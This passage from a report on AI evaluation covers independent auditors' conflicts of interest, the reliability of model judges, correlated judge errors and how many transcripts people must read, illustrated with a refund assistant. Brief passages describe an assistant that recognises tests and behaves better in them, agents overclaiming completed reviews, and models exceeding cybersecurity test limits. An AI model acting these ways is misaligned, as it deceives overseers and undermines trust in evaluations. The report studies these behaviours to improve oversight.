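New York City has more experience with compulsory audits. Since 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an annual independent audit for bias and publish a summary. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and races, so this law does require someone to look at results. But a 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found serious weaknesses in the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff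 found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

These were only possible violations, and the review did not test whether the bias audits were accurate. But it shows that even a law requiring auditors to examine results can fail if the officials enforcing it overlook companies that don't comply.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a company they depend on. Anthropic is paying for evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, which also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. Anthropic publicly disclosed the payments and said that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments.

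METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of companies' models. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth during their six days at OpenAI. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

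Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about this pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is better evidence of the problem than anything their critics have offered, because it describes an effect on a real report.

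Defenders of the current arrangements reply that few people have both the necessary skills and no ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge a report but does not remove the pressure. Pooled funding would help more, and a law guaranteeing access would answer Gyges's point that a company can withdraw it.

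There are also few outside evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, while the largest AI companies have thousands. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money may not be its main constraint. Six people can read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at a company like Anthropic, and will have to use the same unreliable AI reviewers that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI.

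AI products also change faster than most audits can follow. Anthropic's instruction limiting Claude's replies to 100 words reached users on 16 April 2026 and was gone by 20 April, so an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it. An embedded team could notice such a change, but only if its task covers that product. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest training run, for example, would not cover a change of this kind.

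The public may take a favourable audit to mean more than it does. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results hold outside the specific test setting. If an auditor approves the refund assistant after checking only that it protects customers' card numbers, a customer may assume that its refund dates are right too. Apollo's plan to list the questions it could not assess is a sensible precaution, although many people will read only the conclusion.

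Outside testing can create new risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Evaluators sometimes run such tests with weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do, so each additional organisation that runs them needs its own secure systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even evaluators with good access to documents depend on employees to tell them which ones matter. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

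OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to working with outside assessors and was about to complete contracts with several of them, which it did the following month. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may break a confidentiality rule by sharing information with an evaluator. The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the employees.

Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they may make other OpenAI employees more cautious. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. But if employees are afraid to mention a problem, Apollo may not know to ask OpenAI about it. METR has proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff in private,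 but this would help only if employees trusted that the conversations would stay private.

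## Whether repeating an automated evaluation removes its misses

Running a test suite again costs much less than paying staff to read transcripts or hosting outside evaluators in the office. A developer can find most hidden faults by repeating the tests if most misses are random, but if most are systematic, the developer needs new tasks, new marking instructions or a human reader.

### What repetition averages out

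A score is an average over tasks, trials and verdicts, and each of these adds some variation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates this variation from the bias of the judge, which is a constant tendency to mark too high or too low. Suppose a suite has n tasks, the system attempts each task m times, and the same judge marks each attempt v times. A simplified version of the model then gives the average squared distance between the score and the true pass rate:

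expected squared error = B² + T/n + R/(n × m) + J/(n × m × v).

B is the judge's bias, T is the variance between tasks, R is the variance between trials of the same task, and J is the variance between verdicts on the same transcript. More tasks shrink the T, R and J terms, more trials shrink the R and J terms, and more verdicts shrink only the J term. None of them shrinks B², because the judge has the same bias on every task.

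For pass-or-fail marks, the bias follows from the error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The refund judge passes 40% of wrong deadlines and fails 2% of correct ones. When the assistant is right 90% of the time, the bias is

0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.022,

so the average score is 92.2% when it should be 90%.

Repeating an evaluation may reduce its error only slightly. Suppose that the assistant always gets the deadline wrong on a tenth of refund questions and never on the rest, and that the judge's mistakes are random. One run of 200 refund tasks has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Ten runs of the same tasks reduce it to 1.3 points, while one run of 2,000 different tasks, which takes the same number of trials, reduces it to 0.6. But the score also has a bias of 2.2 points, which neither method reduces. The total error therefore falls only from 2.9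 points to 2.6 with repeated runs or 2.3 with different tasks. With 2,000 tasks, the bias is more than three times the standard error.

If the developer only wants to compare two versions of the assistant, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. But a judge may favour the style of one version, which would not cancel out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this kind of preference in its model of judged benchmarks and calls adding more tasks futile against it.

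More consistent verdicts do not always make a ranking clearer. In Ayyagari's main ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, and six would still have been too close with a perfectly consistent judge.

### Ten runs of the refund tests

A developer looking for a single fault may care less about the average score than about whether the fault ever shows up. One run of the original suite, with its five refund tasks, has a 73% chance of missing the wrong deadline. Ten runs include 50 attempts at a refund task, so the chance of missing it every time is

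0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

That large improvement depends on the judge having an independent 60% chance of catching each wrong date. The judge might instead recognise 60% of faults every time and never recognise the other 40%. If the developer doesn't know which group this fault is in, the chance of missing it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or 75%, after one run, and still 40% after ten.

| How the judge treats wrong deadlines | Missed after 1 run | Missed after 10 runs | Missed after 100 runs |
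|---|---|---|---|
| It catches each one with a 60% chance | 73% | 4.5% | almost 0% |
| It always catches 60% of faults and never the rest | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Its instructions never mention deadlines | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two judges are nearly impossible to distinguish using a single run. In the last row, the catch rate is zero, so the developer would learn nothing about refund dates even by running the suite every night for a year.

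Even when repeated runs catch an error, someone has to notice it among the other marks. Ten runs produce 2,000 marks, and on average only three of them are fails caused by a wrong deadline.

The rule for combining runs matters too. Suppose that any failed refund task blocks the release, and that this fault is the only cause of failures. One run then blocks the release about 27% of the time. If the developer reruns a failed suite once and accepts a pass, the fault has to show up twice, which has a probability of

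0.266² ≈ 7%.

Using the majority result of three runs also does worse than a single run, blocking the release about 17% of the time. Both rules discount occasional failures as chance, but this assistant does fail occasionally.

Developers have a reason to rerun failed tests. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of correct replies across a 200-task suite, each run would produce about four false alarms, and fewer than one run in 50 would have none. But someone could read four failed transcripts in eight minutes, at two minutes each, and find out which failures were real.

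### How often judges contradict themselves

Recent studies have measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when the same evaluation is repeated under the same conditions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts, and ran the standard set-up three times on the same day with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The overall score stayed within 1.2 points, but the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on an average of 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so the changes almost cancelled out.

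Most of the changes were in close comparisons. The judge's verdict changed on a rerun for about 43% of the prompts it had scored as exact ties, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Repeating the judgement therefore helps most where the two answers are about equally good.

A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Yorke asked the judge for only a verdict, with no reasoning, and removed some other instructions, only 5.6% of the outcomes changed on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the score fell by about four points. The experiment had no human marks, so it cannot show which set-up was more accurate.

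A newer judge with a more clearly defined task was more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 runs in which an agent had not completed a review. The judge classified each run by whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed to have covered everything. It judged identical material eight times and returned the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time.

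Repetition can achieve little with a judge this steady, because it will nearly always repeat its mistakes too.

The overall rate of contradiction can still mislead, because most cases are not failures. If all the refund judge's mistakes were random, it would contradict itself on about 8% of refund conversations from one run to the next, which might look like minor noise. On the wrong deadlines alone, the rate would be

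2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

If the judge missed 40% of the wrong deadlines but its verdicts on them rarely changed between runs, most of those misses would be systematic. A developer therefore has to measure how often repeated verdicts disagree on confirmed failures, so someone has to confirm those failures first.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model judge mark passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities, and found that its marks matched across repeated runs much more closely than they matched people's marks. The study measured agreement by F1 score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Across three runs, the judge's F1 score against itself was about 0.8 for both Hausa and isiXhosa. Against human marks, it was below 0.2 for both, even with credit for partial overlaps. The human markers also agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with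 itself, so some of the gap reflects disagreement among people about what to mark.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that collecting repeated verdicts from a judge under one set of instructions measures only noise. To learn about the judge itself, a developer needs cases marked by humans or several wordings of the instructions.

### Mistakes that different models share

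The shop could also ask a different model, which would catch many of the failures the first judge missed if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Three independent judges that each catch 60% of wrong deadlines would together catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if the shop investigated every deadline that any of them flagged. If all three always missed the same ones, they would together catch only 60%.

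Different models' mistakes overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, so the models a developer would most like to use as judges may be the least independent.

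Kim and colleagues also had some of the models grade the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The standard measure of what a panel is worth is its effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, this number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

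As the correlation between judges' errors rises from zero to perfect, the value of ten judges falls from that of ten independent judges to that of one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those shared mistakes, the judges chose the label "contradiction".

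*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten openly available models, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ. However many models joined it, a panel would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges at the first study's correlation and 4.9 at the second's.

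Adding a human grader may bring more independence than adding another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This evidence comes from forecasting rather than grading, and one of the three models was the older GPT-4o. But if human graders differ from models in a similar way, one person's marks could reveal more than those of several extra model judges.

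Even unrelated judges may all ignore a wrong date if they follow the same instructions and these omit deadlines.

### Failures that judges passed with the answer in front of them

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on medical reasoning that people had already marked as bad. Two models had tried to diagnose 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, such as diagnostic accuracy and use of evidence. The researchers collected 142 failures, each with a human score of 0.25 or less out of 1.

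Four judges then received the case, the marking instructions, the complete answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

| Judge | Failures with a valid mark | Failures passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

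HuatuoGPT, the only judge specialized in medicine, passed all 138 failures. Chance is a very poor explanation for this, because a judge with even a 5% probability of rejecting each failure would pass all of them less than once in a thousand attempts. The other judges' totals do not show whether they would pass the same answers again.

GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the answers that had failed for a wrong diagnosis, but 97.0% of those that had failed for weak reasoning about alternative diagnoses. It was fairly good at checking a diagnosis against the reference diagnosis it had been given, but very poor at judging the reasoning. The refund judge's task is closer to checking a diagnosis, provided that the judge has the correct deadline.

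These results are weak evidence about today's best judges, because three of the four tested were small models with about eight billion parameters and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Two of the judges had also written the answers, and both gave their own work higher scores than the other judges did. Because the set contained only failures, the results don't measure how well the judges recognised good answers.

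Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) test more recent judges on a different task in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare literature reviews by human authors and nine AI systems, without knowing who or what had written each one. The experts ranked the human reviews first for overall usefulness, while Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, ranked them eighth out of ten.

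The judge put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts had, so a developer who compared only AI systems could have thought it reliable. But it seriously misjudged human writing, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge would probably have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

Qwen and a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed on which review was more useful in about 75% of comparisons. Qwen agreed with the experts in only 61%, while the experts agreed with one another in 86%. A developer who relied on DeepSeek-V3.2 to check Qwen would therefore have overestimated how well Qwen matched the experts' judgments.

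Newer judges agreed more closely with the experts. The rank correlation with the experts' order, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-5.4 did worse than Qwen on whether the citations supported the claims, with a correlation of 0.37.

Zhao and colleagues improved the judges by showing them similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research gaps taken from human-written reviews. This raised the correlation on overall usefulness to 0.79 for Qwen, 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude. Information from people therefore partly corrected the judges' systematic errors.

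These studies weaken the claim that judges are too unreliable to use. They also show that a judge can improve greatly overall and still be poor at one part of the job, so better models do not settle whether judges are reliable enough.

### Systems that behave differently in a test

Repeating an evaluation also fails to remove misses when the system recognises the test and behaves better in it than with customers, because each run repeats the clues that let the system recognise it.

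Suppose the refund assistant gives the wrong deadline to 10% of real customers but, because it recognises the test, to only 1% of invented ones. The chance of catching the error on any one refund task falls from 6% to 0.6%. Ten runs of the suite would then miss the fault with a probability of

0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 74%,

which is about the same as a single run of a test that the assistant did not recognise.

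The invented customers might write clearer messages or have simpler order histories than real ones, which would affect the score in the same way even if the assistant weren't trying to deceive anyone. The developer can reduce the difference by building tests from recorded conversations, but can only find out whether any difference remains by checking the assistant's work with real customers.

### When the judge changes instead of the system

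Developers often compare an assistant's score this month with last month's. If the company that supplies the judge model has replaced it in the meantime, the score can change even though the assistant has not.

Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, 4.6, score the same saved answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The average fell from 8.33 out of 10 to 7.64. A developer who saw only the two averages could have concluded that the systems under test had become worse. Using the same version of the scoring model each time prevents this until the supplier retires that version. The platform Ayyagari used withdrew an older version of Gemini during his study, before he could compare it with the newer one.

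Suppose a new version of the refund judge catches 80% of wrong deadlines instead of 60%. The assistant's measured pass rate on refund conversations falls from 92.2% to 90.2% even though the assistant has not changed, and the shop may spend a week looking for a fault in it. A more lenient judge is more dangerous, because the measured pass rate could then stay steady while the assistant gets worse.

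The shop can tell the two explanations apart with a fixed set of human-marked cases. It could save 100 replies with wrong deadlines and 100 with correct ones, and have every new version of the judge mark them. If the old version catches 60 of the wrong deadlines and the new one catches 80, the judge must have changed, because the replies are the same. A difference of 20 is about three times what chance would typically produce, even if all the judge's mistakes were random. The shop should not use these replies as examples in the judge's instructions, and people need to mark them again whenever the refund policy changes.

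Such a set can also reveal that a judge was wrong from the start, but only about the kinds of failure it contains.

### A study that could settle the question

Yorke collected repeated verdicts from her judge but had no human marks to compare them with. Ajmal M. and colleagues had human marks, but they reported a single set of totals for each judge. To separate random misses from systematic ones, a study needs repeated verdicts and blind human review of the same cases.

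The shop could do this with 500 refund conversations chosen at random, about 50 of which would contain a wrong deadline. The judge would mark each conversation ten times. Two people who know the refund policy would also mark each one, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's, and a third would settle their disagreements. At two minutes per conversation, the first two people would need about 33 hours in total.

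For each confirmed wrong deadline, the shop would then count how many of the ten verdicts had caught it. If the misses were random, most counts would be near six, and all ten verdicts would miss the same wrong deadline only about once in 10,000 cases. If all ten verdicts missed 20 of the 50, the judge would have a systematic blind spot. Three verdicts per conversation would be too few, because a judge with a 40% chance of missing each wrong deadline would miss the same one three times in a row about 6% of the time.

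The shop should also ask the assistant each of the 50 customers' questions ten more times. If an error appears once in ten attempts, the shop should run more trials. Finally, staff should check whether the test suite has a task similar to each failed conversation.

A general answer would require repeating the study on several products, with current models as judges. If most failures had counts between one and nine, more runs would be worth paying for. If most had counts of zero, the money would be better spent on rewriting the judge's instructions and having people read more conversations.

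## How many cases people must read to find or measure a failure

Reading takes staff time, so the shop needs to know how many conversations are enough. A reader has to notice the wrong refund deadline only once to find it, but measuring how often it occurs takes several times as many conversations of the same kind, because she has to mark enough of them for luck to have little effect on the result.

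### The chance of finding a fault

The calculation is the same as for the automated tests. If the error occurs in a share p of conversations and a reader catches a share c of the errors she reads, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p × c)^n.

The refund assistant gives a wrong deadline in 0.5% of its conversations. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong deadlines they read, so that each conversation has a 0.4% chance of revealing the fault. If staff read 50 random conversations a week, which takes 100 minutes at two minutes each, their weekly chance of finding it is

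1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%.

On average they would need about 5.5 weeks to find the fault, and by then about 2,750 customers would have received a wrong date. There is a 13% chance that they would still have found nothing after ten weeks. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, they would have to read 748 conversations, which would take about 25 hours.

Husain and Shankar advise reading up to 20 transcripts a week. If the transcripts were chosen at random, a team reading 20 a week would take 13 weeks on average to find this fault. Their initial review of 100 would have a 33% chance of finding it, but a 98% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of conversations. The initial review therefore suits a new product with many common faults better than a mature one with a few rare ones.

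Reading more often also shortens the delay in finding a failure, even if the total number of conversations read stays the same. If staff read 50 conversations every week instead of 200 every four weeks, the average delay falls from 7.3 weeks to 5.5.

None of these figures apply to a fault that nobody on the staff would recognise, because the catch rate is then zero.

### Reading where a fault is likely

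Staff can find the wrong deadline much faster if they read only conversations about refunds, because 10% of those contain it. They then need to read 36 conversations, which takes 72 minutes, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The table also covers the version of the fault that affects only gifts, in which all 100 of the week's gift conversations contain a wrong deadline.

| Conversations sampled at random | Needed if 10% of all refund deadlines are wrong | Needed if only gift deadlines are wrong |
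|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 748 | 3,744 |
| Refund conversations | 36 | 186 |
| Refund conversations about gifts | 36 | 2 |

Staff could also read refund conversations that the judge passed, about one in 23 of which contains a wrong deadline. Reading 85 of these conversations would give staff a 95% chance of finding at least one error that the judge missed.

Targeted reading finds faults only in places someone already suspected. Suppose the assistant also promises free repairs that the shop doesn't offer, in 0.5% of conversations, none of them about refunds. Staff who read only refund conversations will never find this out, but staff who read 50 random conversations a week will find it in 5.5 weeks on average, even if nobody thought to check for it.

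### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose staff read 50 random conversations and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all conversations contained an error, and the readers never missed one, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Lower error rates would produce clean samples more often, so this sample can't rule out a rate below about 5.8% with 95% confidence.

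If n random cases contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 50 cases, that upper limit is about 6%, or 6,000 of the shop's weekly conversations.

Readers who miss some errors can rule out less. If they catch 80%, the limit becomes

3 / (50 × 0.8) = 7.5%,

which is 15 times the actual rate of wrong deadlines. To rule out a rate above 0.5%, the shop would need about 750 clean conversations. This is almost the same number as before because the question is nearly the same: how much must staff read before a fault of this size would probably have shown itself?

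The shop could combine 15 weekly samples of 50 conversations with no failures, but only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. If the developer releases a new version every month, the shop has to restart the count each time. The rule also requires random selection, because finding no failures in refund conversations doesn't show how often the assistant fails in conversations about repairs.

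### Measuring the error rate directly

Once staff know that the assistant gives wrong deadlines, they will want to know how often. The simplest method is to mark a random sample of refund conversations and use the share that is correct. If the true share is a, the standard error is

√(a × (1 − a) / n).

If *a* is 90%, people must read 225 conversations to get a standard error of 2 percentage points, which takes seven and a half hours. The result would then usually fall between 86% and 94%, which corresponds to between 300 and 700 wrong deadlines a week. That is precise enough to decide whether the fault deserves attention, but not to detect that it has become slightly worse.

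A random sample of all conversations would require far more reading. Staff would have to read 4,975 conversations to estimate the 0.5% rate with the same standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

Stratified sampling lets the shop's staff read more of some kinds of conversation without distorting their estimate of the overall error rate. They divide the conversations into groups, called strata, choose at random within each, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all conversations. If they read 50 refund conversations and 50 others and find five wrong deadlines, all in refund conversations, the raw error rate is 5%. But the error rate among refund conversations is 10%, and these make up only 5% of all conversations, so the weighted rate is 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

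Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested stratified sampling on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by how confident the model said it was, then ran 5,000 simulations of people checking 200 of them. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. When the simulated reviewers checked the same number of answers in every group, their estimate of that percentage was typically wrong by 4.56 points. When they checked each group in proportion to its size, the typical error fell to 2.46 points.

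A plain random sample of 200 answers would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling helped a little, about as much as checking 50 more answers would have. Equal sampling was much worse than not grouping at all, because it uses too many of the checks on small groups that barely affect the total. An ideal allocation, using information no reviewer would have in advance, was hardly better than the proportional one, with an error of 2.41 points.

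The method can work even when the model's confidence is inaccurate, because the groups help as long as the model is wrong more often in some than in others. Most of the models that Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident, some severely.

The figure of 225 assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80% of wrong deadlines and raise no false alarms would report an error rate of 8% when the true rate is 10%. If the shop knows their catch rate, it can divide 8% by 0.8 to get 10%, but it needs 288 conversations for the same precision. If it knows only that the catch rate is between 70% and 90%, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8.9% to 11.4%, even if staff read every refund conversation.

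### Correcting the judge's score

A model judge can mark all 5,000 refund conversations in a week, so it is tempting to use its pass rate instead. Take a judge slightly stricter than before, which passes 95% of correct deadlines and still passes 40% of wrong ones. When the assistant is right 90% of the time, the judge's verdict is correct in

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5%

of conversations. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would manage 90%.

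This judge's pass rate is 89.5%, almost exactly right, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Now suppose that a new version of the assistant is right only 80% of the time. The judge's pass rate falls to

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84%.

The judge is 55 percentage points more likely to pass a correct deadline than a wrong one, so its score moves by only 55% of any real change in the share of correct deadlines. A real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 5.5 points.

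The shop can undo this if it knows the judge's error rates. Solving the first section's formula for a, the true share of correct results, gives

a = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

For the two versions of the assistant, this gives (0.895 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 90% and (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 80%, as it should.

Medical statisticians have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts it to model judges. But the shop has to estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies any mistake in those estimates. If the shop put the true-pass rate at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected score would be 86.8% instead of 90%.

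The uncertainty has three sources. Write q for the observed pass rate, t for the true-pass rate and f for the false-pass rate. If the judge marks M conversations, and the calibration sample contains n₁ correct deadlines and n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + a² × t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (t − f)².

Having the judge mark more conversations shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many conversations people have marked, so automated marking can't replace the calibration sample.

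Even if the first term is zero, the shop needs about 497 human-marked conversations for a standard error of 2 points, more than twice as many as it needs without the judge. That figure assumes an ideal mix of 398 correct deadlines and 99 wrong ones, and staff would have to read about 990 random conversations to find 99 wrong deadlines. If they took the wrong deadlines only from conversations the judge flagged, the sample would leave out the errors it missed, and its catch rate would appear to be 100%. With an ordinary random calibration sample, the shop needs 552 human-marked conversations.

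A better judge can reverse the comparison. Under the formulas in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the corrected score needs fewer human marks once the judge's accuracy passes about 85%, if the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and the system is right half the time. The threshold rises to about 93% for a system that is right 90% of the time. The refund judge is correct on only 60% of wrong deadlines.

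The same paper compared seven current AI judges with human votes in Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' replies. None was good enough for the correction to beat human marking alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The correction removed the bias on Chatbot Arena, which was its main purpose. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide because the researchers used only a tenth of the human votes for calibration.

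### Using the judge to adjust a human sample

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust for chance in which conversations were sampled. Suppose staff mark 160 random refund conversations and find that 140 of the deadlines, or 87.5%, are correct. The judge passes 139 of the same 160, or 86.9%, but it passes 89.5% of all refund conversations. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more wrong deadlines than refund conversations do overall, so the shop should raise its estimate.

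In the original method, the shop would raise it by the full difference of 2.6 points. This judge makes many mistakes, however, so some of the difference is probably noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that depends on how useful the judge's verdicts are:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample).

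The shop ignores the judge if the weight is zero and uses the original method if it is one. The best weight here is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 87.5 + 0.53 × 2.6, or 88.9%.

The number of human marks saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human marks. With plenty of conversations that only the judge has marked, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the human sample alone. For this judge ρ² is about 0.29, so the shop needs about 160 human-marked conversations (225 × 0.71).

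| Method | Human-marked conversations for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 225 |
| Corrected judge score, ideal mix | 497 |
| Corrected judge score, random calibration sample | 552 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 213 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 160 |

This comparison assumes unlimited judge-marked conversations for all four methods that use the judge. For the tuned method, one week's 5,000 would work nearly as well, and it would then need 162 human marks. The corrected score would need 588 even with the ideal mix.

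The two approaches differ so much because the correction uses the human marks only to learn the judge's error rates, and ignores the fact that 90% of the deadlines in a random calibration sample were correct. Prediction-powered inference uses that fact and relies on the judge only for a small adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction when both use a large random sample. It also proves that for pass-or-fail marks, no method does better than the tuned version under the same general conditions.

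With few human marks, the tuned method loses some of this advantage, because the shop has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the resulting estimate can be less precise than one based on the human marks alone. The adjustment helps only above a minimum sample size, and it never helps if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human marks.

### How much human marking a judge can save

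Choi and colleagues tested how often the correction reduces the number of human marks needed. They had eight models answer questions and judge one another, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. The correction needed fewer human marks than a random human audit of the same precision for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images.

An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human marks needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human marks as using no judge. The largest reduction came from using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. A human audit alone would have needed 1.45 times as many marks as that pairing.

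Running the judge also costs money. For the six successful pairs, using it saved money only if a human mark cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. At two minutes per conversation and $20 an hour, a human mark costs about $0.67, so the judge would have saved money for only two of the six pairs.

These results are partly too generous to the judges, because they assume the ideal mix of right and wrong answers and leave out the work of finding enough wrong ones. They are also partly too harsh, because Choi and colleagues tested only the correction, which performs poorly in the refund example too. With tuned prediction-powered inference and a large enough sample, a poor judge would at worst have saved people no reading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and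 can allow them to differ between kinds of answer.

All the questions were also multiple-choice with known answers, and the human audits were simulated, so the six out of 56 figure can't be applied to customer conversations.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers an automated judge that is right at least half the time but makes mistakes at least as often as the system it judges. The paper proves that such a judge can't reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half, however many cases the judge marks. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses ordinary random sampling and pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge makes at least as many errors as there are failures to count, so its verdicts give limited information about the number of failures.

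This condition does not quite hold for the refund judge, which is wrong in 8.5% of conversations, compared with 10% for the assistant. A more general version of the theorem covers such judges and limits the reduction to a factor of 2 / 0.85, or about 2.4. The actual reduction, from 225 to 160, is a factor of 1.4.

In experiments on MMLU, an older set of exam questions, the reduction stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a far weaker one. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on the choice of models. It matters most for developers of the strongest systems, who may have no judge better than the system they want to test.

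Dorner and colleagues also point out the main exception, a task that is much easier to judge than to do. Suppose the shop gave the judge the full refund policy, and the judge then passed 99% of correct deadlines and only 5% of wrong ones. Tuned prediction-powered inference would in theory need 33 human marks instead of 225. But 33 conversations would contain only about three wrong deadlines, far too few to confirm that the judge is that accurate.

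### Why each release needs new human marks

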